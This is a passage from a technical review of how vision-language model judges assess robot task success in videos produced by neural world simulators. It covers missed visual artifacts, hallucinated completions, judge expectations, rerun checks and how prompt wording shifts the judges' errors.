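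The models did worst by far at naming the artifacts. The task is demanding because a model must select every correct option out of six, and there can be several. A model that found only one of two artifacts may therefore have received no credit. Random selection would succeed about 1.6% of the time, so the best models did better than chance. Tang and colleagues give scores by task and difficulty but not by artifact type, so their results do not show whether vanishing objects are harder to notice than distorted ones. Their two examples of failure are a paddle that passes through the hull of a boat in a small part of the picture, and two footballs that become one and then two again. A block and a box in a robot video could show either error.

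A model may also seem to notice faults when it is only guessing from the wording of the question. Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the ImplausiBench test in *TRAVL* to prevent this. It pairs 150 real videos with 150 generated ones that start from the same frame but contain a physical violation, such as an object that teleports, splits or vanishes. Both videos in a pair share one multiple-choice question, with three plausible answers, three implausible ones and "none of the above", so the correct answer depends on which video the model sees.

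Motamed and colleagues checked for clues in the wording by giving the questions to language models without the videos, and rewrote the options when the models did too well. GPT-4o still got about 22% right, compared with 14.3% for random guessing, so a few clues probably remained. On an earlier test, Impossible Videos, it got 51.2% right without the videos, compared with 20% for guessing. Researchers could check a success detector similarly by giving it the instruction without any frames.

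For the main results, the models answered an open question about whether the events looked real or implausible, and why. People then watched each video and decided whether the answer was right:

| Model | Correct on generated videos | Correct on real videos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, before training | 3.3% | 98.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, ordinary fine-tuning | 34.0% | 45.3% |
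| LLaVA-NeXT, TRAVL | 52.7% | 47.3% |

The TRAVL training method adds two steps to the model. One compares parts of a single frame with each other, which helps with distorted or duplicated objects. The other tracks points through the video and lets the model compare image patches only along the same path, so it can check whether a moving ball is still the same ball.

TRAVL training made LLaVA-NeXT much more likely to label both generated and real videos implausible. When it only had to label each video plausible or implausible, the model correctly labelled 10% of the generated videos implausible before training and 84% after. But the share of real videos it labelled implausible also rose, from 1.3% to 42.7%. Balanced accuracy improved from 54% to 71%, but a success detector that rejected every clip this model labelled implausible would reject many successful attempts.

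### Results for newer models

Later models do better, particularly when the question names the fault. *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) collected 761 generated robot videos and had two annotators label each for five kinds of fault. It also included 130 real demonstrations, which it treated as free of faults. Each vision-language model saw 16 evenly spaced frames and a question about one fault. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance.

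| Fault | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object appears, vanishes or is duplicated | 0.919 | 0.911 | 0.829 |
| A rigid object changes its shape or appearance | 0.843 | 0.735 | 0.764 |
| An object moves before the robot touches it | 0.800 | 0.744 | 0.728 |
| A rigid part of the robot bends or stretches | 0.795 | 0.770 | 0.757 |
| One solid passes through another | 0.781 | 0.683 | 0.654 |

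All three models were best at detecting objects that appear or vanish and worst at detecting solids that pass through each other. A missing cup can be obvious in any frame after it vanishes, whereas a block passing through a lid may be visible in only a few frames and a small part of the image.

The high scores for vanishing objects seem to conflict with *GTASA* (2026), which describes such changes as a blind spot. It tested GPT-5.2-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 94 generated videos whose validity all the annotators agreed on. The models classified only 55–58% correctly, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few videos. When asked to describe the invalid videos, they left out the inconsistencies and described the content as if it made sense. The models were older than those in *RoboProbe*, and they were asked whether a video was valid overall, not whether it had a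 particular fault. Success detectors' prompts usually ask about the task, so they don't ask about particular faults either.

Models may also fill in what they expect to see. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) uses still photographs edited to remove an essential part of an object, and finds that models often report the part as visible. Lee and colleagues suspected something similar when a judge described a gripper closing around a drawer handle it never held.

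*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models' yes-or-no answers with human ratings of generated robot videos. When judging whether objects and robot arms kept their number and identity, GPT-6 Astra was right 71.5% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 70.5%. Qwen3.6-27B had an accuracy of 50.0% and an F1 score of 66.7% on a separate category covering implausible shapes, sizes and deformations. A model that always answered "plausible" would get the same scores if half the videos contained a violation.

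That split makes it possible to work out the errors of the other models. Let *t* be the share of plausible videos that a model accepts and *v* the share of videos with a violation that it accepts. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{t + 1 - v}{2}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2t}{t + v + 1}$$

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Plausible videos accepted (*t*) | Videos with a violation accepted (*v*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
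| GPT-6 Astra | 65.2% | 73.3% | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.5% | 77.4% | 94% | 49% |
| WorldPhyReward, fine-tuned by Chu and colleagues | 76.7% | 79.9% | 93% | 39% |

These estimates assume that the models gave few invalid answers, which affect accuracy and F1 differently. They suggest that GPT-6 Astra missed about two thirds of the shape faults and that even a model trained on such videos missed more than a third. An AUROC like those in *RoboProbe* would not show this leniency, because it measures only whether faulty clips get higher fault scores than sound ones. A model can rank clips well and still answer "plausible" too often, and a different threshold would help in that case.

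### An impossible event and a change that never happens

A generated video can also be wrong because something that should change doesn't. Suppose a robot puts butter in a hot pan and turns away to fetch a plate. The video is wrong if the butter has become a sponge when the camera turns back, but it is also wrong if the butter hasn't melted at all, even though no single frame would look wrong.

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) uses 225 tasks designed to separate these cases. Each task starts a process such as pouring, burning or falling, then hides it by turning off the lights, blocking the view or turning the camera away. For videos that followed the task's instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro separately judged whether the process continued while hidden, whether anything physically impossible happened, and whether the scene stayed coherent. Its prompts instructed it to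 ignore artifacts when judging progress, and not to count a missing change as a violation when judging physics.

| Video model | Process continued | No impossible event | Scene stayed coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4% | 82.6% | 66.5% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1% | 85.5% | 69.7% |
| Genie 3 | 2.9% | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.0% | 72.2% | 88.2% |

HY-WorldPlay had the most coherent scenes of the nine models tested, but its processes never continued while out of view. A frozen scene has few opportunities to become incoherent, so a filter for artifacts would keep many of these videos. The models can often generate a process that stays in view. In a comparison using Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process continued in 84.6% of videos where it was fully visible and 17.4% of those where the view was interrupted. *MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier tests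 of memory kept the object in view or hid a scene where nothing was changing.

The percentages are approximate because annotators often disagreed about the same videos. Gemini's answers about progress matched an annotator's 79.5% of the time, while two annotators matched each other 74.7% of the time. Balanced accuracy was lower, at 64% for Gemini and 62% between annotators.

A change missing from the generated video affects the depicted outcome but not the executed one. If the robot's task was to melt the butter, the real actions would have succeeded, but the video shows unmelted butter. A judge that reads the video correctly returns "failure", which is a false negative against the executed outcome. A judge that assumes the butter melted returns "success", which matches the executed outcome but is a false positive against the depicted one. Better artifact detection would not prevent either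 error.

### Measuring geometry without a judge

Software can also measure some of these faults directly. *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation* combines two measurements, neither of which needs a matching real video:

- DROID-SLAM estimates the camera's movement and the depth of each point from the video. It then predicts where points from one frame should appear in the next. The reprojection error is the distance between that prediction and where the points seem to be. It grows when the frames do not fit a single three-dimensional scene.
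- SEA-RAFT estimates how each pixel moves between frames. The score is the average end-point error, the average distance between two estimates of where a point ends up. It grows when surfaces change in ways that make them hard to follow.

The anomaly score standardises both errors and adds them, with more weight on the one whose values are less spread out:

$$S = 0.67\,z_{\text{3D}} + 0.33\,z_{\text{photometric}}$$

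where each *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Generated robot videos had higher and more variable scores than real ones, with many more extreme values.

The score can still miss serious faults. When the robot fails to touch the object, nothing deforms and the anomaly score stays low. The study gives this as the reason filtering made the estimate worse on the eggplant-lifting task. In another test, a video edited by a generative model had a lower average reprojection error (0.143) than the natural original (0.187). When the researchers replaced single frames with corrupted images, the method never detected them, and the error sometimes dropped to zero, probably because DROID-SLAM could not match any points.

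The study does not show that the anomaly score predicts judge errors. It compares GPT-4o's success rates on generated videos with success rates on the real robot, without labels for what each generated video showed, so it cannot separate GPT-4o's mistakes from the simulator's. The better average also hides errors in opposite directions:

| Task | GPT-4o, random videos | GPT-4o, low-anomaly videos | Real robot |
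|---|---|---|---|
| Put eggplant into pot | 70% | 73% | 100% |
| Lift eggplant | 74% | 64% | 75% |
| Put carrot on plate | 48% | 75% | 80% |
| Stack blue cup on pink cup | 63% | 79% | 45% |
| Put cup on plate | 76% | 82% | 95% |

When only the low-anomaly videos were used, the average error per task fell only from 20 points to 18, and two of the five estimates got worse. To test the score properly, researchers would need people to label the outcome shown in each video. They could then check whether GPT-4o's verdicts are wrong more often on high-anomaly videos.

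More specific measurements agree better with people. To detect a bending robot arm, Yang, Ni and colleagues track points on each rigid part and find the single rotation *R* and shift *T* that best explain their movement. For a point that starts at *x*₀ and is later at *xₜ*, on a part of length *L*, the unexplained movement is

$$r = \frac{\lVert R\,x_0 + T - x_t \rVert}{L}$$

If the part stays rigid, *r* is close to zero. To detect a vanished object, the software looks for a track that ends inside the picture before the video ends and that no other track continues. Combining most of the measurements with a vision-language model's answers gives better results than Gemini 4 Argon on all five faults, with an average AUROC of 0.894 compared with 0.828.

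The geometric measurements also help by selecting which frames to show the model. For solids that pass through each other, the same Gemini model with the same basic prompt had an AUROC of 0.781 on evenly spaced frames and 0.894 on frames selected by the geometric analysis. Much of the model's difficulty therefore came from evenly spaced frames missing the relevant moment. However, each of the five geometric checks wrongly flags 8–18% of the real demonstrations.

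### From a missed fault to a wrong verdict

All these tests measure whether a model notices a fault. A success detector judges whether the robot completed its task, and it can miss a fault and still reach the right verdict. If a mug in the background changes colour while the robot puts a carrot on a plate, the detector can miss the change and still judge the carrot's placement correctly. It can also miss a cup vanishing after a failed grasp and correctly return "failure" because the gripper is empty.

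Videos that follow the instruction but change the identity or number of objects are probably common. WorldPhyReward rated 88.6% of videos from one version of the LTX-2.5 video model as following the instruction, but only 42.9% as keeping the identity and number of objects consistent. By these ratings, at least 45.7% of the videos (88.6% minus 42.9%) followed the instruction but contained such a fault. The exact share is uncertain because WorldPhyReward makes many errors. Still, rejecting every video with a fault would remove many that appear to show the requested result.

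A judge can notice visual faults and still misjudge whether the task succeeded. In the examples from Jeon and colleagues, GPT-4o recognised objects that fell apart, yet it gave high scores to rollouts in which no object fell apart but the scene hardly changed. Conversely, the prompted Qwen3-VL model in *GigaWorld-1* gave useful scores for whether a video matched the task but worthless ones for physical realism.

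A judge may even report a fault and still pass the clip. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens by asking the same judge about both faults and success on generated videos with human labels for each. Such a study would begin with videos that depict a failure and contain a fault in the object the robot has to move. Here is an invented result for 200 of them:

| Did the judge report the fault? | Videos | Passed as successes | False positive rate |
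|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| No | 80 | 28 | 35% |

The judge is wrong more often when it misses the fault. Even if it detected every fault and its error rate was then 20% throughout, it would still pass 40 videos instead of 52. That improvement is itself uncertain, because the videos where it misses faults may be harder to judge for other reasons.

The judge in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* has to choose the cause of the outcome from a list that includes "robot_grasped", "teleported" and "vanished" before it gives a verdict. It also rates physical realism separately, from 1 to 5. A researcher could use these outputs to count the clips marked as both "vanished" and successful, then have people check them. However, naming the cause first is meant to influence the verdict, so the error rate might differ for a judge that only decides whether the robot completed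 the task.

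## Failures that look like completed tasks

If the instruction is "put the cube in the bowl", a neural simulator can generate a last frame that shows the cube in the bowl without ever showing a proper grasp or release.

*Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* names three failures of this kind that its judge has to reject:

- Ghost contact: the object moves although the gripper is only near it, or touches it for a moment.
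- Coasting: the object keeps moving toward the goal after the gripper has let go.
- Frame jump: the object appears at the goal after a sudden break in the video.

### One clip with each failure

The next table applies each failure to the cube clip. One judge sees only the last frame, and the other follows the whole process.

| Failure | What the video shows | Judge of the last frame | Judge of the whole process |
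|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost contact | The gripper closes 1 cm to the left of the cube, but the cube rises with it and ends up in the bowl | Success | Failure, because the cube moved on its own |
| Coasting | The gripper lets go halfway, and the cube glides through the air into the bowl | Success | Failure, because the cube reached the bowl without the robot |
| Frame jump | The cube is in the gripper in frame 50 and in the bowl in frame 51 | Success | Failure, because the cube teleported |

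All three clips can end in exactly the same image as a real success. When they do, a success detector given only that image cannot tell them from a real success, however accurately it interprets the image.

Whether these verdicts are errors depends on how raters label the clips. All three are depicted successes if raters judge only the cube's final position, but depicted failures if raters count implausible interactions as failures, as in *Mitty*.

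The executed outcome is fairly clear in the first two cases. A real gripper that closed beside the cube would have left it on the table, and a real cube released halfway would have landed short of the bowl. The frame jump is harder to judge because the video skips the part that determines the outcome. The remaining actions might have carried the cube to the bowl and released it there, in which case the process judge's "failure" would be a false negative against the executed outcome.

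A process judge also needs closely spaced frames, or a jump may look like ordinary motion.

### A judge that names the cause first

*Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* uses Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge. The model receives every frame, the task, and a success criterion, such as a toaster door being closed and latched. Its prompt includes a warning that the video may show a hallucinated result, and it must judge whether the robot caused the outcome through physical contact.

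The required output format fixes the order of the answers:

1. Did the robot cause the outcome, and how? The options are that the robot pushed the object, the robot grasped it, the object teleported, it vanished, it moved by itself, the gripper passed through it, the robot made no attempt, or something else happened.
2. Did the attempt succeed, and how confident is the judge?
3. Did the gripper touch the object?
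4. How realistic is the physics, from 1 to 5?

A verdict of success requires that the final state is correct, that the robot caused it, and that the gripper was still touching the object when the goal was reached. The explanation comes before the verdict because a language model generates its answer from left to right. If the verdict came first, the explanation could merely justify one based on the last frame.

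These rules should reduce false positives, but they can cause false negatives. The prompt includes a rule that objects have no momentum. A judge that applied this literally would fail a robot that drops the cube into the bowl from 2 cm above, or one that rolls a ball into a goal. The rules suit a toaster door better than pick-and-place, so anyone who reuses the prompt should adapt them to the task.

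The paper does not measure the benefit of naming the cause first, because it has no comparison with a judge that gives its verdict first. Its experiments used the judge to choose among ten candidate action sequences per scene in RoboCasa, an engine-based simulator of household tasks. The robot's success rate rose with the number of candidates, but that gain depends on the video model as well as the judge, and the procedure also ranked candidates by realism, confidence and contact.

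### Completion learned from successful demonstrations

A false success can start in the simulator. The usual explanation for such hallucinated successes is that robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations.

Xu and colleagues give a simple argument for why such data may teach a model to ignore the actions. Let *x* be the starting scene, *a* the actions and *f*(*x*, *a*) a model's prediction of the outcome. Suppose that each scene in the training data appears with only one action sequence, π(*x*). Then define a second model that never looks at the actions:

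$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

On every training example, *h* makes the same prediction as *f*, so it has the same training error. A model can therefore assume that a cup will rise whether the grip is firm or loose without increasing its training error. Xu and colleagues point out that this does not prove that trained models behave like *h*. A model may still learn something about the actions from similar scenes with different actions.

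Their experiment with a real Franka robot arm provides more direct evidence. They first adapted Ctrl-World to the scene using successful demonstrations, then continued training with different data. The test used 15 action sequences that had failed when the robot executed them. An automatic measure compared each predicted outcome with recorded images of a success and a failure, and counted it as "success-like" if it was closer to the success. Three people also judged videos from two of the models without knowing which model had generated each one.

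| Data for further training | Success-like by the automatic measure | Success by majority vote of the raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| 31 ordinary successes | 15 of 15 | Not reported |
| The same, plus 24 altered sequences that still succeeded | 15 of 15 | Not reported |
| The same, plus 90 altered sequences that failed | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Adding failures helped, but adding more successes did not. The human votes for the two models differed on eight sequences, all in the same direction. If the models were equally prone to false successes and the sequences were independent, a split that uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time. Some sequences came from the same demonstration, so the evidence is a little weaker. The automatic measure also counted more successes than people did, which is a reason not to treat it as a substitute for the outcome shown in the frames.

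The kind of failure in the training data may matter too. In LIBERO, Xu and colleagues trained a model on either 140 failures from a policy's own attempts or 140 failures made by altering successful demonstrations. The model also predicts a value for how well its actions will turn out. Before this training, it gave 79% of failing sequences a value above 0.5. Training on the policy's own failures reduced this to 67%, and training on the altered demonstrations reduced it to 47%. An altered demonstration matches the original up to the change, so the data contain two outcomes for nearly the same situation. However, the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the shared beginning may not be the only reason for the larger reduction.

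Fewer predicted successes do not always mean better predictions. On the long LIBERO tasks, the same model gave a high value to only 2.5% of failing sequences, but it also gave a low value to 99% of successful ones.

In *MiraBench*, Yang and colleagues tested how further training on successful demonstrations affects DreamDojo, a robot world model. The smaller version improved from 14% to 92% on completing ordinary tasks, but its score for preserving failures fell from 48.7 to 23.1 out of 100. The larger version made a similar gain on ordinary tasks, and its score for preserving failures stayed at 12.8.

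Before the extra training, the smaller model completed only 14% of ordinary tasks, yet its failure score implies false successes in 51% of the failure tests. The two scores evidently use different standards. The failure test is based on whether the altered rollout still resembles the successful one, so the model might be penalized when little happens in either video. The altered actions were also only assumed to fail, since nobody had executed them. The results fit the explanation from training data, but the experiment with the Franka arm is better evidence for it.

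*Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) reports that its model hallucinated successes when the actions were noisy, and that training on noisy data reduced the problem. *WorldGuide* (2026) adds failures from disturbed simulations and half-trained policies to its training data, so that the model learns to predict erroneous movements instead of correcting them into successes. *WorldFailBench* (2026) finds that changing the scene often affects success less in generated rollouts than in reference executions.

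Some evidence also counts against a purely data-based explanation. The world model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, but it still generated realistic failures, such as a robot stopping short of its target. These are selected examples, so they show that such a model can generate failures but not how often it does so when it should. Zhu and colleagues also show their model correctly predicting that a misaligned square will not fit over a stick. In another case it missed the moment when the square got stuck, though they describe such errors as relatively rare.

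Including failures in the training data does not fully prevent false successes. The video model in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* was trained on both successes and failures. When people scored its rollouts, the policies' success rates had a correlation of 0.982 with those in RoboCasa but were consistently too high. The scoring rules counted progress without contact as a failure, so the remaining false successes must have looked physically acceptable, or the raters missed the fault.

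### Completion suggested by the instruction

Many video models also receive a text description of the task. If the text is "put the cube in the bowl", the model may generate a cube in the bowl because the text mentions it, even if the robot's actions would not have put it there.

*Completion Aware Guidance for World Action Models* (2026) provides indirect evidence. Its models generate a video of the future together with the robot's actions, and these videos often omitted the decisive step. For example, the robot would hold an object above the target without releasing it. Giving more influence to the relevant words in the instruction reduced the share of incomplete videos from 79% to 40% in one setting.

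Generating the missing step is useful for these models because the actions follow the video. In a simulator, the actions are already fixed, so the same influence could make the model generate a release that the robot never performed. The 79% also shows that generated video can err toward failure.

A result from *MiraBench* suggests that the wording of the instruction is not the only reason models show failed tasks as completed. For models controlled by text, Yang and colleagues described the failure in the instruction. Kling 3.0 Omni completed 100% of ordinary tasks but scored only 35.9 for preserving failures. Since the instruction did not ask for success, the model's tendency to complete the task presumably came from its training or the starting image.

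Some designers withhold the task instruction from the part of the model that predicts the future. In *JEPA Dots* (2026), this part receives past observations and actions but not the instruction, so the same observations and actions produce the same prediction for every task. This removes one cause of false successes, but the model may still predict that a cube next to an empty bowl will end up in the bowl, because that is what usually happens. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* uses only a general text prompt so that the model relies on the images of the robot's motion, but its videos are still too optimistic.

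None of these studies reports a direct test of how the instruction affects the simulator's output, so we don't know what share of the false successes it causes. Such a test would give one simulator the same failing actions with the task instruction, with neutral text, and with an instruction for another task. People would then count the successes depicted in each group.

### Judges that report what they expect

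The judge can also cause a false success. The instruction describes the result and the scene contains the right objects, so the judge may infer that the task was completed. GPT-4o probably made this error when it gave high scores to *RoboWorld* rollouts in which the scene hardly changed, because those videos never showed the task being completed.

*From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video models answer from such expectations. The test used pairs of short videos with similar scenes, where the expected event happens in only one. For example, a ball knocks over a row of dominoes in one video and passes beside them in the other. A second group of pairs contrasts a normal event with an impossible one, such as an object that starts moving without a cause.

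The question is the same for both videos in a pair, so a model that relies on what usually happens will get one right and the other wrong. Zhao and colleagues trained two of the models on 660 pairs and tested all models on another 168:

| Model | Correct on expected events | Correct on unexpected events | Both videos correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 97.6% | 14.9% | 13.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 98.8% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
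| VideoLLaMA3-7B, trained on pairs | 84.5% | 51.2% | 41.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, trained on pairs | 92.3% | 50.6% | 45.8% |

On expected events alone, the models without this training look excellent, much as the *WorldSimProbe* judge looked good on expert rollouts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the untrained models, getting both videos right in 32.7% of pairs. GPT-4o reached 31.0%. Near misses, which most closely resemble a robot just failing to touch its target, made up 22 of the test pairs. GPT-4o got both videos right in seven of these pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in five. Flipping a coin for each video would get both right in about five or six pairs.

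Poor eyesight does not fully explain the errors. In a preliminary test, VideoLLaMA3 missed the gap between the ball and the dominoes when judging the video, but found it when asked about a single frame. To locate the problem, Zhao and colleagues checked whether InternVL2.5 described the decisive event correctly before giving its verdict. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| Unexpected videos | Total | Event described correctly | Wrong verdict despite a correct description |
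|---|---|---|---|
| Expected event does not happen | 41 | 15 | 1 |
| Impossible event | 127 | 9 | 6 |

When the expected event did not happen, the model's mistakes were usually in its description. When it described the event correctly, its verdict was almost always correct too. With impossible events, it rarely described the violation, and in six of the nine cases where it did, it still accepted the event as normal, though nine cases are too few for a reliable rate.

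These results matter for a judge that reports the cause before its verdict, because that order can help only when the judge reports the cause correctly. If the gripper closes beside the cube and the cube rises anyway, a judge that reports "grasped" will then return "success".

Zhao and colleagues also tested prompts that asked for an observation, then an explanation, then a verdict. On IntPhys2, a separate test of possible and impossible events, the prompt alone changed InternVL2.5's accuracy from 50.2% to 49.1% and VideoLLaMA3's from 49.0% to 49.8%. Both models scored about what guessing would achieve.

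Training models to give their observations first helped on the paired videos. InternVL2.5 got both videos right in 45.8% of pairs when its paired training included observation-first answers, and in 34.5% when it didn't. But those answers also contained expert-checked descriptions of the decisive events, and this extra information may explain the gain as much as the order does.

The tested models are older or smaller than the Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judge, and the videos are not robot rollouts, so the error rates should not be applied directly to current success detectors. The paired design is still worth copying. A researcher could match each successful rollout with a near miss from the same starting scene and count how often the judge gets both right.

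### Checking a success with different noise

Generating a video again may reveal that the success it showed was a chance event. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, used this idea while training robot policies on LIBERO tasks that their world model had not seen. The model generates each new group of frames by gradually turning random noise into images, so different noise can produce a different video from the same actions.

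Their check works as follows:

1. The policy acts in the world model, and Qwen3-VL judges the resulting video.
2. If the verdict is "success", the program runs the same actions again with fresh noise at every step.
3. Qwen3-VL judges the new video.
4. If the new verdict is "failure", the program excludes the rollout from the training update.

In one example, the robot has to put a bottle of barbecue sauce in a basket. The judge passes one video and fails another, although the robot's actions are identical in both.

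Wang and colleagues do not report how often successes failed this check, or how many that passed it were false. They do report that the check made generating rollouts take about 1.3 times as long. If a second run takes as long as the first, the judge initially passed roughly 30% of rollouts, but this figure can't be used to tell how many of those passes were wrong.

The evidence that the check helps comes from the trained policies, which the team tested in LIBERO itself:

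| Task group | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% | 65.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 46.0% | 47.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 56.8% | 60.2% |
| LIBERO-Long | 30.8% | 35.8% |

A second version of the world model, trained on ten demonstrations from each group, also gave better policies with the check in all four groups, but the gains are small. Each success rate comes from 500 attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for the five-point gain on LIBERO-Long runs from about −1 to 11 points. That interval does not account for variation between training runs. The consistent gains suggest that the check removes some harmful rewards, but they do not show the remaining false positive rate.

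### Why the same hallucination can pass twice

The check detects only outcomes that change with the noise, so it cannot detect a false success that the simulator generates nearly every time. If the judge passes a newly generated video of a given action sequence with probability *q*, and the two runs are independent, the sequence passes both with probability *q*².

Take 100 action sequences that would fail when executed. For 80 of them, a false success is rare and depends on the noise. For the other 20, the simulator has learned to complete the task:

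| Kind of false success | Sequences | *q* | Pass once | Pass twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the noise | 80 | 10% | 8 | 0.8 |
| Recurs | 20 | 90% | 18 | 16.2 |
| Total | 100 | | 26 | 17 |

The check removes almost all of the chance successes but only a tenth of the recurring ones. It cuts the false successes from 26 to 17, and about 95% of those that remain are recurring. It also discards some correct successes. If a sequence that really works has a *q* of 80%, a fifth of its successes are lost.

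Rerunning the simulator with new noise does not change its training, the starting image or the actions. If the model has learned from demonstrations that a cup always follows a closing gripper, it will probably generate a rising cup from almost any noise. This check is therefore least likely to catch false successes caused by one-sided training data.

The check can also miss errors caused by the judge's expectations, because the same model judges both videos with the same instruction. When Qwen3-VL judged recordings from LIBERO itself, only 61.1% of its success verdicts were correct on LIBERO-Goal, compared with 90.6% on LIBERO-Object. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the check offers limited help when the judge is unreliable.

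A failed check does not prove a hallucination either, because the judge's answers vary. Qwen3-VL answers five times for each video, and at least four answers must be "success". If each answer has an independent 80% chance of being "success", the video passes with probability

$$0.8^5 + 5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

Even an identical second video would then fail about a quarter of the time. Judging the first video again would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judge.

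A researcher could measure the errors that the check misses by taking the sequences that pass twice, running them in LIBERO from the same starting states, and having people label both generated videos.

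## How instructions, reference videos, camera views and thresholds shift the errors

A judge can return different verdicts on the same generated video if researchers change its prompt, the images it receives or the passing score. Suppose a robot puts a cup on a plate, and the cup loses its handle on the way. The judge will probably pass the attempt if its prompt allows for deformed objects, but may fail it if the prompt penalises them.

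### Opposite instructions about artifacts

In *WorldArena*, the prompt tells the success judge to tolerate object deformation, colour shifts, and small changes in the robot's path and the video's length. The judge must still fail a rollout if the robot uses the wrong arm, handles the wrong object or leaves the scene in a clearly different final state. The aim is to assess whether the policy did the task without blaming it for the simulator's rendering errors, such as a missing handle, since the policy chooses only the actions.

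Sharma and colleagues use a vaguer prompt, which only warns GPT-4o that the video may contain artifacts. The score is 1 if the robot completed the instruction and 0 if it did not. The prompt does not specify whether a half-melted carrot on a plate counts as a carrot on a plate, so that judgment is left to GPT-4o.

Other prompts are strict. Tseng and colleagues told their judge to fail unclear or poor-quality videos, and the judge in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* must fail videos in which an object reaches its goal by teleporting. These prompts are strict because an impossible sequence of events can still end in a correct final image.

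While testing whether objects stay consistent in generated video, Yang and colleagues found that models using an earlier four-grade scale chose the top grade too often. Their own prompt therefore allows only two answers and tells the model not to choose "consistent" by default. For objects that pass out of view and return, the model must flag an inconsistency whenever it is unsure. These prompts do not ask about task success, but a success detector could also approve too often.

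| Treatment of artifacts | Example | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Forgive deformation and colour shifts | *WorldArena* | False positives, when the artifact creates the apparent success |
| Mention artifacts without a rule | Sharma and colleagues | Either, depending on how the judge interprets the warning |
| Fail unclear videos | Tseng and colleagues | False negatives, when a person could still see the outcome |
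| Fail impossible events | *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* | False negatives, when the same actions would have worked in reality |

An example from *WorldArena* shows why it is hard to write a general rule about artifacts. In a task with red, green and blue blocks, the block in the gripper changes from green to red. If the robot has to arrange the blocks by colour, the finished row may contain two red blocks and no green one. A judge that forgives the colour change would pass a video that shows the wrong arrangement, but its verdict could still match the executed outcome, because a real block would have stayed green. If the judge forgives the change in the peg that becomes thin enough for its hole, however, it produces a false positive against the executed outcome.

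The benchmark also has a separate, much stricter prompt for video quality. A video that shows human hands in place of the robot arm can get at most 2 out of 5 for following the instruction, and one in which objects pass through the robot gets the lowest score for interaction. A rollout can pass the success judge and still receive a poor quality score. Keeping the two scores separate is sensible as long as nobody treats a success verdict as evidence of realistic physics.

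The judge's leniency may have affected the benchmark's results. The benchmark's team tested five versions of a policy in two world models, and success rates were consistently higher in both than in RoboTwin. The team suggests that the world models had partly overfitted to successful trajectories. A lenient judge would also raise the success rates, and the paper reports no human check of the judge's verdicts that could separate the two causes.

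Neither *WorldArena* nor Sharma and colleagues compare their prompt with the opposite instruction on the same clips, so their results do not show how far the wording shifts the errors. A comparison needs two groups of labelled clips: successes with a harmless artifact, and failures in which an artifact makes the ending look right. Here is an invented result:

| Clips | Passed with the forgiving prompt | Passed with the strict prompt |
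|---|---|---|
| 30 successes with a harmless artifact | 27 | 15 |
| 30 failures with a misleading artifact | 18 | 6 |

The strict prompt lowers the false positive rate from 60% to 20%, but it raises the false negative rate from 10% to 50%. A third prompt could do better than both by specifying which artifacts matter. It could tell the judge to ignore artifacts in the background, fail any clip in which an object reaches the goal by changing shape or teleporting, and answer "cannot be judged" if an artifact hides the outcome. Researchers would need to test this prompt on the same clips, because a more detailed rule only helps if the judge applies it correctly.

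### Judging with and without a reference video

The success judge in *WorldArena* receives five frames from a reference video of the task done correctly and five from the generated rollout. Each set contains the first frame, the last frame and three from in between. The prompt puts most weight on comparing the two last frames.

A reference can clarify a vague instruction. "Adjust the bottle" could mean turning it upright or moving it, and a picture of the finished task shows which is meant. A reference can also show how far a drawer has to close. This should reduce errors that come from misunderstanding the task.

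However, the reference video shows a successful attempt with different actions, so it does not reveal what happens when the policy's own actions are executed. If the policy drops the bottle in RoboTwin but the world model shows it standing upright, the generated ending will match the reference. The judge will then return "success", which is a false positive because the executed attempt failed.

Comparing last frames can also cause false negatives. The rollouts in *WorldArena* run until they are more than 20% longer than the reference video. A robot may finish the task on time and then move its arm back across the scene or knock the object over. The last generated frame then differs from the last reference frame, even though the robot completed the task. Whether this should count as a failure depends on the success criterion, which may require the object to stay in place.

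Yang and colleagues removed the real reference frames from the input to their success judge, InternVL3-78B. When the judge was given real frames beside the generated ones, it relied too much on whether the robot's arm was in the same position. It therefore penalised world models whose videos reached the goal through a different movement, which produced false negatives relative to the outcome shown in the video. Yang and colleagues explain the direction of this error but not its size.

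The final version shows the judge 16 evenly spaced generated frames and the task instruction. The prompt directs the judge to track the objects through the whole sequence and not to require any particular arm pose. The judge gives one verdict for the whole video, because frame-by-frame verdicts could miss a task that the robot completed halfway through.

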